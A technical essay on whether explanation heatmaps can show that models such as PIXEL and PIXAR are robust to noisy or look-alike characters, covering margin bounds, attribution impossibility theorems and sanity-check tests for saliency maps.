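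Heatmaps could also help explain how PIXEL copes with substitution. At 80% substitution, some of the text is still intact. PIXEL might recognise the altered words by their shape, or it might ignore them and rely on the intact ones. If it ignores them, its accuracy would probably collapse at 100% substitution. Rust and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by adding up the relevance on altered and unaltered patches over many sentence pairs. Three maps are too few for that, and a direct test at 100% substitution would be simpler.

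The figure lacks two comparisons needed to show robustness. It has no maps for noisy inputs that PIXEL got wrong. If those maps are just as clear, readers can't use a map's clarity to judge whether noise has spoiled the answer. The figure also has no map from a less robust model, such as BERT or a version of PIXEL fine-tuned without noise. If a model that fails on most noisy inputs also produces clear maps, clear maps are not a sign of robustness.

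These missing comparisons matter because a clear map is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers produce clear maps less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that noisy inputs give clear maps 95% of the time when the model is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who starts out thinking that right and wrong answers are equally likely should then raise the probability of a right answer from 50% to only 51% after seeing a clear map. If wrong answers gave clear maps just 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 90%. The three panels show no wrong answers, so readers can't use them to estimate how often wrong answers come with clear maps.

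### How much a few examples can prove

Suppose a model gets a share p of noisy inputs wrong. If someone draws n noisy inputs at random, the chance that the model gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random inputs, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
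|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The PIXEL figure has two noisy panels. Even if Rust and colleagues had chosen both at random, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

But the panels show only correct predictions, and the formula gives no bound on the failure rate when cases are chosen because they are correct. A model that failed on 90% of noisy inputs would still have a more than 99.9% chance of getting at least two out of 100 right, which is enough to fill a figure with two noisy panels.

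The same formula works for the maps, but it then bounds the share of inputs whose maps change noticeably. If 300 randomly chosen inputs all had similar maps before and after noise, that share would probably be below 1%, but the share of wrong answers could still be much higher.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent, and they may be far from it. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) tested whether classifiers could still identify brain CT slices with stroke damage after they added simulated noise. Their main test set had 809 slices from only 10 patients, and slices from the same brain tend to be similar. If a model classified 809 independent slices correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.4%. If the model instead got either all or none of each patient's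 slices right, the 809 correct slices would count as only 10 independent successes, and the bound would be 26%. Ghosal and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole patients when they estimated the uncertainty of their comparisons.

They also repeated the training, which Rust and colleagues did not do for their noise tests. In one experiment, they trained each of three designs five times and tested them at five noise strengths. The main score was average precision, which measures how well a model ranks damaged slices above undamaged ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.30 on these slices. Direct classification of the noisy slices averaged 0.861, and a design that learned to remove noise and classify at the same time averaged 0.840. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.063 to 0.019, so it is unclear which design was better.

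Another of their tests put an existing noise-removal network in front of an existing classifier whose training history was unknown. The network did not help. Average precision ranged from 0.694 to 0.901 across the noise settings without it, and from 0.509 to 0.797 with it. The drop was large at the three milder settings. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that researchers must evaluate image quality separately from how well a model ranks the slices.

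The choice of score also mattered. Although the same classifier without noise removal ranked slices fairly well, it found at most 12.8% of the damaged slices at the usual cut-off of 0.5. A classifier that never reported damage would be right on the 567 undamaged slices, or 70% of the test set. A figure limited to correct predictions could show many steady predictions from such a classifier but no damaged slices.

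### How later pixel-based models coped with noise

Tai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *PIXAR*, built a pixel-based model that writes text as well as reading it. PIXAR draws its answer patch by patch, and text-recognition software converts the drawing into characters. Tai and colleagues compared it with GPT-2, a token-based model of similar size, on two tests. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and bAbI asks simple questions about a short story. They replaced a random share of the letters in each prompt with look-alikes and measured the percentage of correct answers:

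| Letters replaced | LAMBADA, GPT-2 | LAMBADA, PIXAR | bAbI, GPT-2 | bAbI, PIXAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1 | 13.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 9.1 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Tai and colleagues correctly conclude that PIXAR is more robust at high rates of substitution, but it only overtakes GPT-2 at 10% substitution on LAMBADA and 20% on bAbI, where both models get fewer than 5% of answers right. At 1% substitution, PIXAR is less robust. It keeps 66% of its clean accuracy on LAMBADA and 58% on bAbI, while GPT-2 keeps 88% and 81%.

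Reading text as pixels therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to look-alikes. PIXEL's fine-tuning included noisy examples, which may explain much of its far better result on part-of-speech tagging, since Tai and colleagues tested PIXAR without any fine-tuning on these tasks. LAMBADA is also harder because it requires the exact missing word, while a tagger can often identify a noun from its neighbours.

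A more recent model renders each word or word piece as a separate small image, then predicts the next token from an ordinary list of tokens. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared it with a token-based model of similar size trained on the same text. They replaced random characters in LAMBADA and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens would have a perplexity of k.

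| Chance of replacing each character | Token-based model | Pixel-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 18,581 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 46,543 | 242 |
| 0.3 | 63,840 | 311 |
| 0.4 | 73,288 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 79,457 | 485 |

Yang and colleagues report that perplexity grew by a factor of at most 3.49 for the pixel-based model and 294 for the token-based one, but they calculated the two figures differently. The 3.49 is the noisiest perplexity divided by the clean one, 485/139. The same calculation for the token-based model gives 79,457/269, or about 295. Their 294 is the increase as a multiple of the clean value, which would be 2.49 for the pixel-based model. The mistake makes little difference because the gap between the models is enormous by either measure.

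Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss, so perplexity ratios make the gap between the models look larger than it does when measured in loss. Noise added about 1.25 to the pixel-based model's loss and 5.69 to the token-based model's, or about four and a half times as much.

The token-based model's perplexity is also suspiciously high. Its vocabulary has 32,001 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a perplexity of 32,001. With a fifth of characters replaced, the model's perplexity was even higher. This may be because the model had to predict the corrupted tokens themselves, which would be hard for any model trained on clean English.

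A more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues divided the noisy text into tokens as if it were still clean. They say that in practice noise nearly always changes how a sentence splits into tokens, and they leave that problem for future work. Their test therefore gives the pixel-based model information about word boundaries that it would not have in normal use. The test shows that the word images withstand noise when the divisions are right, but it doesn't measure how the whole system would perform on noisy text.

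Yang and colleagues also give an illustration that resembles PIXEL's heatmaps. They compare "an apple a day keeps doctor away" with a version containing several look-alikes, and find that the model's internal vectors for the two are close. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is given as 0.89 in the caption and 0.86 in the text. As with heatmaps, these values mean little without a baseline, here the similarity of two unrelated sentences, even though both seem high.

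### Maps that highlight the right word beside a wrong answer

Tai and colleagues also printed heatmaps of PIXAR, but they didn't use them as evidence of robustness. They used the maps, which show attention weights averaged over heads rather than relevancy scores, to examine which parts of a LAMBADA passage the model drew on as it generated text. They found that early layers spread attention over much of the passage, while later layers concentrated on a few word-like groups of patches. When PIXAR generated a long word, it attended widely across the passage for the first patch and then mostly to nearby patches.

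Unlike Rust and colleagues' paper, the PIXAR paper included wrong answers. In one example, PIXAR's attention map highlighted the correct word, "bob", in the passage, but the model wrote something else. In another, the correct answer was "coffee", but PIXAR wrote "water", and its attention was on "water" and related words.

The "bob" example shows that a sensible map can accompany a wrong answer. A reader who saw that map without the output would probably have guessed that PIXAR got the word right. The "water" map fits the wrong answer well, and it looks reasonable unless the reader knows the right one. Tai and colleagues say that the patterns are hard to quantify and describe them only as a hint that the model can pick out meaningful words.

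### Maps that move under attack

Some authors argue the opposite, treating a change in the heatmap as a sign that noise has harmed the model. Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, begin with Grad-CAM maps for photographs of a fire, a flood and a traffic accident. As an adversarial perturbation gets stronger, the colour on the fire photograph moves from the flames and smoke to places without fire. The maps for the other two photographs shift similarly. Lee and colleagues call the effect drastic even at 0.05, the smallest strength they used.

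They then measured the accuracy of their own network on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs from 100 classes. In each trial, the network saw five labelled examples of each of five classes and had to sort new photographs into those classes, so guessing would score 20%. They trained the network on both adversarial changes and Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, usually a small one. Its accuracy in percent was:

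| Strength | Adversarial perturbation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| 0.10 | 78.0 | 88.1 |
| 0.15 | 73.9 | 88.0 |
| 0.20 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| 0.30 | 66.0 | 84.1 |

The strengths in the two columns are not equivalent, because the number limits the size of an adversarial change but is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. Still, the table shows that the model holds up well against one kind of disturbance and loses 22 points under another. At an adversarial strength of 0.10, accuracy fell to 50.5% without adversarial training, compared with 78.0% with it. The opening heatmaps could not show this improvement.

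The maps and the scores also come from different photographs, so readers can't check whether accuracy fell where the maps changed. In the caption to the maps, Lee and colleagues don't say whether the predictions changed or which class each map explains. If the prediction changed and the software switched its target class, the switch alone could have changed the map. If the prediction was still "fire", the change in the map might mean that the network had found other evidence for the right class.

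## What the mathematics allows one to infer

PIXAR's map for the "bob" passage highlighted the right word, but the model's answer was wrong. Small worked examples show how this can happen, and how a map can change completely while the answer stays the same.

### Maps and answers can change independently

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model gives class c the logit 2x₁ + x₂ and class d a constant logit of 2. For the input (1, 0.5), c's logit is 2.5, so the model predicts c. If noise changes the input to (0.7, 0.4), c's logit falls to 1.8 and the model predicts d. The gradient of c's logit consists of its weights, (2, 1), at every input. Any two inputs therefore have the same gradient map for c, even if the model assigns them to different classes.

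Relevancy heatmaps also depend on attention, so they need their own example. In the three-patch model worked by hand earlier, the attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the patches' values were 2, 1 and 0.5 for class c and 0.5, 2 and 1 for class d, and c won by 1.55 to 1.0. Noise can alter the values, the weights or both:

| Effect of the noise | Normalised map for c | Logit of c | Logit of d | Answer |
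|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 1.55 | 1.0 | c |
| Halves every value for c | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 0.775 | 1.0 | d |
| Raises patch 1's value for d from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 1.55 | 1.6 | d |
| Swaps patches 1 and 3 in attention weight and in value for c | 0.03, 0.19, 0.77 | 1.55 | 1.25 | c |

Normalising the maps hides the halving. Drawing both on one raw scale would reveal it, but would not help when noise raises the logit of d, because the contributions to c then do not change.

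Software that always explains the predicted class would switch to d's map after a flip. In this example the reader would see a change, because the two classes rely on different patches. If d's values were instead 1.29, 0.645 and 0.3225, its logit would still be about 1.0, but its map would be the same as c's. Something close to this may well happen with two breeds of dog, since the same head and coat count towards both.

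In the last row of the table, the map reverses but the answer stays the same. A model with more than one source of evidence could behave like this. Suppose a film review contains "dull" in the first line and "tedious" in the last. If noise garbles "dull", a robust model can keep its answer by relying on "tedious" instead, which changes the map.

A stable map is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a stable prediction.

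### What limits a flip

A prediction flips when its margin drops below zero. Write m(x) for the margin at input x, and suppose it can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. Such an L is a Lipschitz constant. If noise adds a change δ of length ‖δ‖, then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than m(x)/L. With a margin m(x) of 2 and an L of 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the answer. If L is 1 instead, that limit rises to 2.

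Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, were the first to prove guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. L only has to hold near the given input, and it can differ between rivals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides the lead over each rival by that rival's L and takes the smallest result. In the invented scores used earlier, "contradiction" led "neutral" by 1.5 and "entailment" by 3.5. If the first lead can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the second by at most 7, the safe distances are 1.5 and 0.5. The guarantee therefore extends only to 0.5, the safe distance for "entailment", even though that class had the lowest score.

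The simpler version with a single constant remains in use. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits it to Tsuzuku and colleagues, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives it for several ways of measuring the size of a change. In every version, the guarantee covers only changes within the safe distance, and a larger change may or may not flip the prediction.

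A heatmap shows neither the margin nor L. The stability of a gradient map depends on how quickly the slopes change from one input to the next, while the stability of the answer depends on how steep the slopes are compared with the margin. For example, a linear model has the same gradient map for every input, but if its slopes are steep compared with the margin, small input noise can change its answer.

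*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also treats robust predictions and robust attributions as separate properties. It describes Lipschitz continuity as a link between them and cites work in which training for one also improved the other. The two may therefore often occur together in practice, even though neither implies the other.

### The chance of a flip under random noise

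Suppose the noise is Gaussian, so that each input number shifts by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the margin is roughly linear over the range of the noise:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ,

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖. With two classes, the answer flips when this term falls below −m. The probability of that is

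Φ(−m / (σ‖∇m‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z.

For m = 2 and σ = 1, four gradients that differ only in length give these results:

| Gradient of the margin | Length | Map after division by the maximum | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.75, 1) | 2% |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0.75, 1) | 16% |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | (0.75, 1) | 31% |
| (4.8, 6.4) | 8 | (0.75, 1) | 40% |

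The four maps are identical, but the flip probability rises twentyfold. The missing information is the length of the gradient, which normalisation removes.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the formula to any number of classes. The same noise can raise two other classes above the predicted one, so adding up the separate probabilities for each class would count some noisy inputs twice. The paper instead uses a Gaussian distribution with one dimension for each of the other classes, which accounts for how much those classes' gradients point the same way.

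The first-order estimate is exact for a linear model. For other models, its error grows with the strength of the noise and the curvature of the margin. Han and colleagues confirmed on small-image classifiers that the estimate was more accurate for weaker noise. For 50 images, computing it took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, while classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each image took almost 20 minutes. The model's predicted probability was a poor substitute because it doesn't change with the strength of the noise.

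They also found that robustness varied widely between classes. One network was much more robust for frogs than for aeroplanes.

The formula also explains why random noise is much less likely to flip the model's answer than an adversarial change of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each of them changes the image by a length of about 388, the square root of 150,528. In a linear two-class model with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1, that noise flips the answer about 2% of the time. An adversarial change directly against the gradient always flips it if the change is just over 2 units long.

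Han and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, the exact result for linear models also holds for other well-behaved noise that affects each input number independently. Look-alike characters aren't this kind of noise, because each substitution changes a whole group of pixels at once, often by a large amount. The first-order formula is therefore of little use for analyzing the noise in the PIXEL figure.

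### Different maps for the same classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier's probabilities do not determine its logits. The probability of class i is

exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. If every logit increases by the same amount g(x), the factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities and answers stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function of the input.

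Adding the same function g(x) to every logit fⱼ(x) leaves the predictions of any classifier unchanged, but it can make the gradient maps perfectly stable. If g(x) = v·x − maxⱼ fⱼ(x) for some fixed image v, the highest logit becomes v·x for every input, so the gradient map of the predicted class is v everywhere except where two classes tie. The altered classifier makes exactly the same mistakes under noise as the original, but its map stays the same even when noise changes the prediction.

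*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes a similar change to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner largely regardless of the class, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

Whether this affects GAE depends on where g enters the network. Chefer and colleagues take gradients of the class output with respect to attention weights, not pixels. If g reaches the logits without passing through attention, ∇A doesn't change and neither does the map. If g passes through attention and the output is a logit, the map can change. In the three-patch model, suppose patch 3's value increases by 20 for both classes. Both logits rise by 2, so c still leads by 0.55 and the probabilities don't change. But the contributions to c become 1.2, 0.3 and 2.05, and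 the map becomes (0.34, 0.08, 0.58), so patch 3 is now the brightest.

GAE maps are more constrained than input gradients, because GAE multiplies by attention and removes negative products. A patch that receives no attention in any layer gets no colour, whatever g is.

One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, because g cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the three-patch model, the patches contribute 0.9, −0.3 and −0.05 to the difference between c's logit and d's, with or without the extra 20. Another remedy is to take gradients of the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that a shift common to all logits does not change maps based on probabilities.

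Gradients of the probability, or of the training loss computed from it, also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the loss and its gradients are close to zero when a model is very confident, so small disturbances can dominate them. They also show that a tiny ripple in the loss can greatly change its slopes. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

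One could object that nobody trains a network with a hidden g. Srinivas and Fleuret try to explain why ordinary networks have structured gradient maps. They hypothesize that a network's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that gradient maps reflect this model more than they reflect how the network tells classes apart.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from 100 classes. One training method brought the implicit model closer to the real images, and another pushed it further away. The second method produced the more accurate network, at 74.87% against 72.20%. Yet that network had the noisiest gradient maps of all the networks they compared, and its maps were the worst at identifying pixels that could be removed without harm. So a more accurate network also had worse maps when nobody had altered the networks after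 training.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients where they can. They add that deletion tests should measure probabilities or accuracy, because a test that measures logits has the same flaw as the maps. Chefer and colleagues measured accuracy in their image deletion tests, so this criticism doesn't apply to those tests.

### Constant shifts

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that give the same answers to the same handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network's first layer has a different bias (a constant added to a sum of weighted inputs), which cancels the effect of the subtraction. Everything computed after the bias is added is identical, and both networks are 98.3% accurate.

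Suppose a pixel in the first network has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 3, which gives 1.5. In the second network, the pixel's value is −0.5, and a bias of 3 brings the sum back to 1.5. The gradient is 3 in both networks, but a map that multiplies the gradient by the input gives 1.5 for the first and −1.5 for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradient maps were the same for both networks, but gradient times input and standard LRP gave different maps. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, gave different maps when the reference was all zeros and the same maps when it was a black image. When they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the Integrated Gradients maps differed even with the black reference. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

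The result concerns two networks built to match, each with its own version of the data, rather than a single network that receives noise. It shows that some maps can change when the model's behaviour does not, so a difference between two maps need not mean that noise has harmed the model.

Chefer and colleagues' maps pass this test. If the bias of the layer that turns patches into vectors cancels the shift, all the later numbers stay the same, and both methods use only attention layers after that point. But a shift inside the attention layer changes the GAE maps without changing the network's output for any input. Attention weights sum to one, so adding a constant k to every patch's value always raises the logit by k, and a bias of −k cancels it.

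Suppose noise changes the three patches' values for c from (2, 1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1, 2) and leaves the attention weights and d's logit alone. The logit of c drops from 1.55 to 0.8, and the answer flips to d. Three versions of the network that differ only in k give these maps for c:

| k | Clean map | Noisy map |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

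All three networks have the same logits for every input, yet the maps reverse completely in one version and barely change in another. When k is large, it outweighs the real differences between values, and the map mostly shows the attention weights. A k of 100 is extreme, but many transformers include a constant in their values, and moving it to the bias of the next step would leave every output unchanged. The stability of GAE maps therefore depends partly on k, which has no effect on the model's robustness.

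### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attribution scores can tell a user how a model would respond if one feature of the input changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs.
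- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features.

Even with one feature, the relevancy score does not determine how a model responds to small input changes. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Model A's output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the halfway point, then stays at 1. Model B's output stays at 0 until 0.9, then rises steeply to 1. Model C outputs 1 everywhere. A and B both get a score of 1, but a small decrease in the feature has no effect on A and a large effect on B. A and C behave identically near the input, but C's score is 0.

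Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both. A user who has only the score therefore can't do better than guessing which of two behaviours the model has, if the method of deciding must work for every model in the class. The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

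The worst case over all possible models might not reflect the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the experiments don't show how well scores for whole patches would do.

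The theorem doesn't cover GAE or Transformer Attribution. GAE has no reference input, and its scores need not add up to any particular value. Transformer Attribution conserves relevance only until it multiplies by gradients, so its final map isn't complete either. This doesn't guarantee that either method works. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain input gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes in a feature, but that result relies on the raw size of the gradient with respect to the input, which a GAE map doesn't contain.

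The paper recommends running the model on many altered inputs. For a function with L = 1, it calculates that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell with over 90% sensitivity whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test needs so many runs because it has to find a rare combination of changes, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Estimating how often random noise flips the model's prediction is much easier, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of noisy copies, whatever the size of the image.

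### When a map does carry information

Several replies accept these theorems but draw narrower conclusions from them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is partly due to scoring features one by one. It proves that such scores fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. GAE scores patches, which are groups of pixels, but the patch grid is fixed in advance and may split an object or a word in the wrong place.

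Other results concern differences between models rather than input noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Stability here means agreement between the rankings from separately trained models, not between those for a clean and a noisy input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that feature attributions often differ between linear models and decision trees.

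The most useful reply for clean-and-noisy comparisons comes from *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which defines when an explanation adds information to a prediction the user already has. Before seeing the explanation, the user knows only that the model is one of the functions in some class that give this prediction. The explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidates, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random labels.

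The answer depends on the class of functions:

| What the user knows about the function | Is its gradient at one input informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear with bounded weights | Yes; the gradient and the output determine it completely |
| It is differentiable | No |
| Its slopes are bounded | No |
| Its slopes are bounded, and so is the rate at which they change | Yes |

A differentiable function's gradient at one point barely constrains the function's values even a tiny distance away, unless there is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

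Günther and colleagues also show that map stability can replace the last condition. If the slopes are bounded and the user knows that the gradient map changes slowly throughout a neighbourhood of the input, the map is informative. This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that stable maps are worth having. It applies to raw gradients, and the stability must hold for every pair of points in the neighbourhood, whereas two similar heatmaps establish it for only one pair.

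An informative map still need not show that the answer is safe. For that, stability has to be combined with the margin and the length of the gradient. Take two classes, and suppose the gradient of the margin changes by at most β per unit of distance near x. Then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ‖∇m(x)‖·‖δ‖ − (β/2)‖δ‖².

With a margin of 2 and β = 1, no input change shorter than 1.24 can flip the answer if the gradient has length 1. If the gradient has length 4, this safe distance is only 0.47. With a perfectly stable gradient map (β = 0), the safe distances are 2 and 0.5, so steepness matters even when the map doesn't change.

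## Tests of whether a map reports the model

A heatmap can be perfectly stable under noise even if it doesn't depend on the model, for example if the method draws the same bright spot in the middle of every image. Researchers therefore need evidence that a method's maps depend on the model before they compare its maps for clean and noisy inputs.

Researchers can test whether a heatmap reflects the model in two main ways. They can change the model and check whether the map changes, or they can delete the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes.

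### Scrambling the model or its labels

In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its maps changed. They replaced all the weights in steps in the cascading version, and randomised only one layer in another. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map for a photograph should differ from the trained network's.

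Their example is a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂). Any change in the weights changes this map. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are less responsive. If the input is (10, 0.1) and the weights change from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the gradient map changes by the same amounts, and the second feature becomes brighter than the first. Gradient times input changes from (20, 0.1) to (10, 0.3), so the first feature still gets nearly all the colour.

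The label randomisation test uses a second network, trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels. That network can memorise its training examples but can't learn what the examples in each class have in common, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that both failing methods had scored well on other quality measures. Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed, because randomisation changed the ranking of the pixels but the maps still looked like the photograph.

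*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that drew fresh random numbers for every map would pass both.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

A method can pass or fail depending on how researchers compare the maps. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. They randomised an image network layer by layer, starting from the output, and measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Maps without the multiplier had about half the SSIM of maps with it, and looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. But rank correlation, which compares only the ranking of pixel values, fell close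 to zero for both versions as soon as they randomised the last layer. Integrated Gradients with the multiplier therefore fails by SSIM but passes by rank correlation.

Both versions passed on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a BERT model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the similarity between maps fell to around zero after randomisation. They think the multiplier matters less for text because each word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its vector, and positive and negative contributions cancel.

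Cosine similarity is especially misleading for maps that are smooth and have no negative scores. For example, the maps (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case for a vision transformer that produces its own map as part of its calculation. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative and their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

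Taking absolute values can also hide a change. If randomisation turns the map (3, −3, 0) into (−3, 3, 0), both nonzero scores change sign, but the absolute values stay the same. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on unsigned maps, which may have skewed the results for methods where the sign matters. It accepts that a good map should depend on the model's parameters, but argues that a method can fail the test for other reasons. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because some of the input's structure survives randomisation from the output end and can keep the score deceptively high.

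*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that low-resolution maps such as Grad-CAM's also stay more alike after randomisation, simply because they contain little detail.

The results of these tests also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld built images that each contained a shape and a digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight the object the network was trained to name. Maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation did so, and they looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original version of the test, but the tests on these redesigned tasks gave no reason to prefer either method.

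These disputes make a single pass or fail result hard to interpret. Still, if a method's maps barely change by any measure, on any task, the method can't provide evidence about a particular model's robustness.

### What is known about relevancy heatmaps

It is unclear whether anyone has run either randomisation test on GAE or Transformer Attribution. The nearest evidence comes from *qZACH-ViT*, which tested gradient attention rollout, a close relative of GAE. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the originals, but their rank correlation and the overlap of their top patches fell. *qZACH-ViT* therefore treats the method's strong scores on other tests with caution.

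So the ranking of the patches depended on what the model had learned, while the overall distribution of scores hardly did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), another transformer study, also found that the choice of measure mattered. Its maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the scores, than by rank correlation.

GAE multiplies gradients by attention weights rather than pixel values, and these weights depend on the input as well as on the model. Randomising a transformer layer by layer from the output end would leave the attention in the early layers as trained until the last steps. Part of a GAE map might survive for that reason, so a fair test would randomise the whole network and report rank correlation and top-patch overlap.

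### Deletion, insertion and unnatural inputs

Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the model at all. Deletion tests, which Chefer and colleagues used for their own maps, check whether the parts that a map ranks highest affect the output most. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. The score should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

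A common summary is the average fall in score as regions are deleted. Suppose a model's logit for an image is 4, and removing three regions in a map's order lowers it to 1, then 0.5, then 0. The falls from the starting value are 3, 3.5 and 4, which average 3.5. If a random order gives logits of 3, 1.5 and 0, the average fall is 2.5, so the map's advantage is 1.

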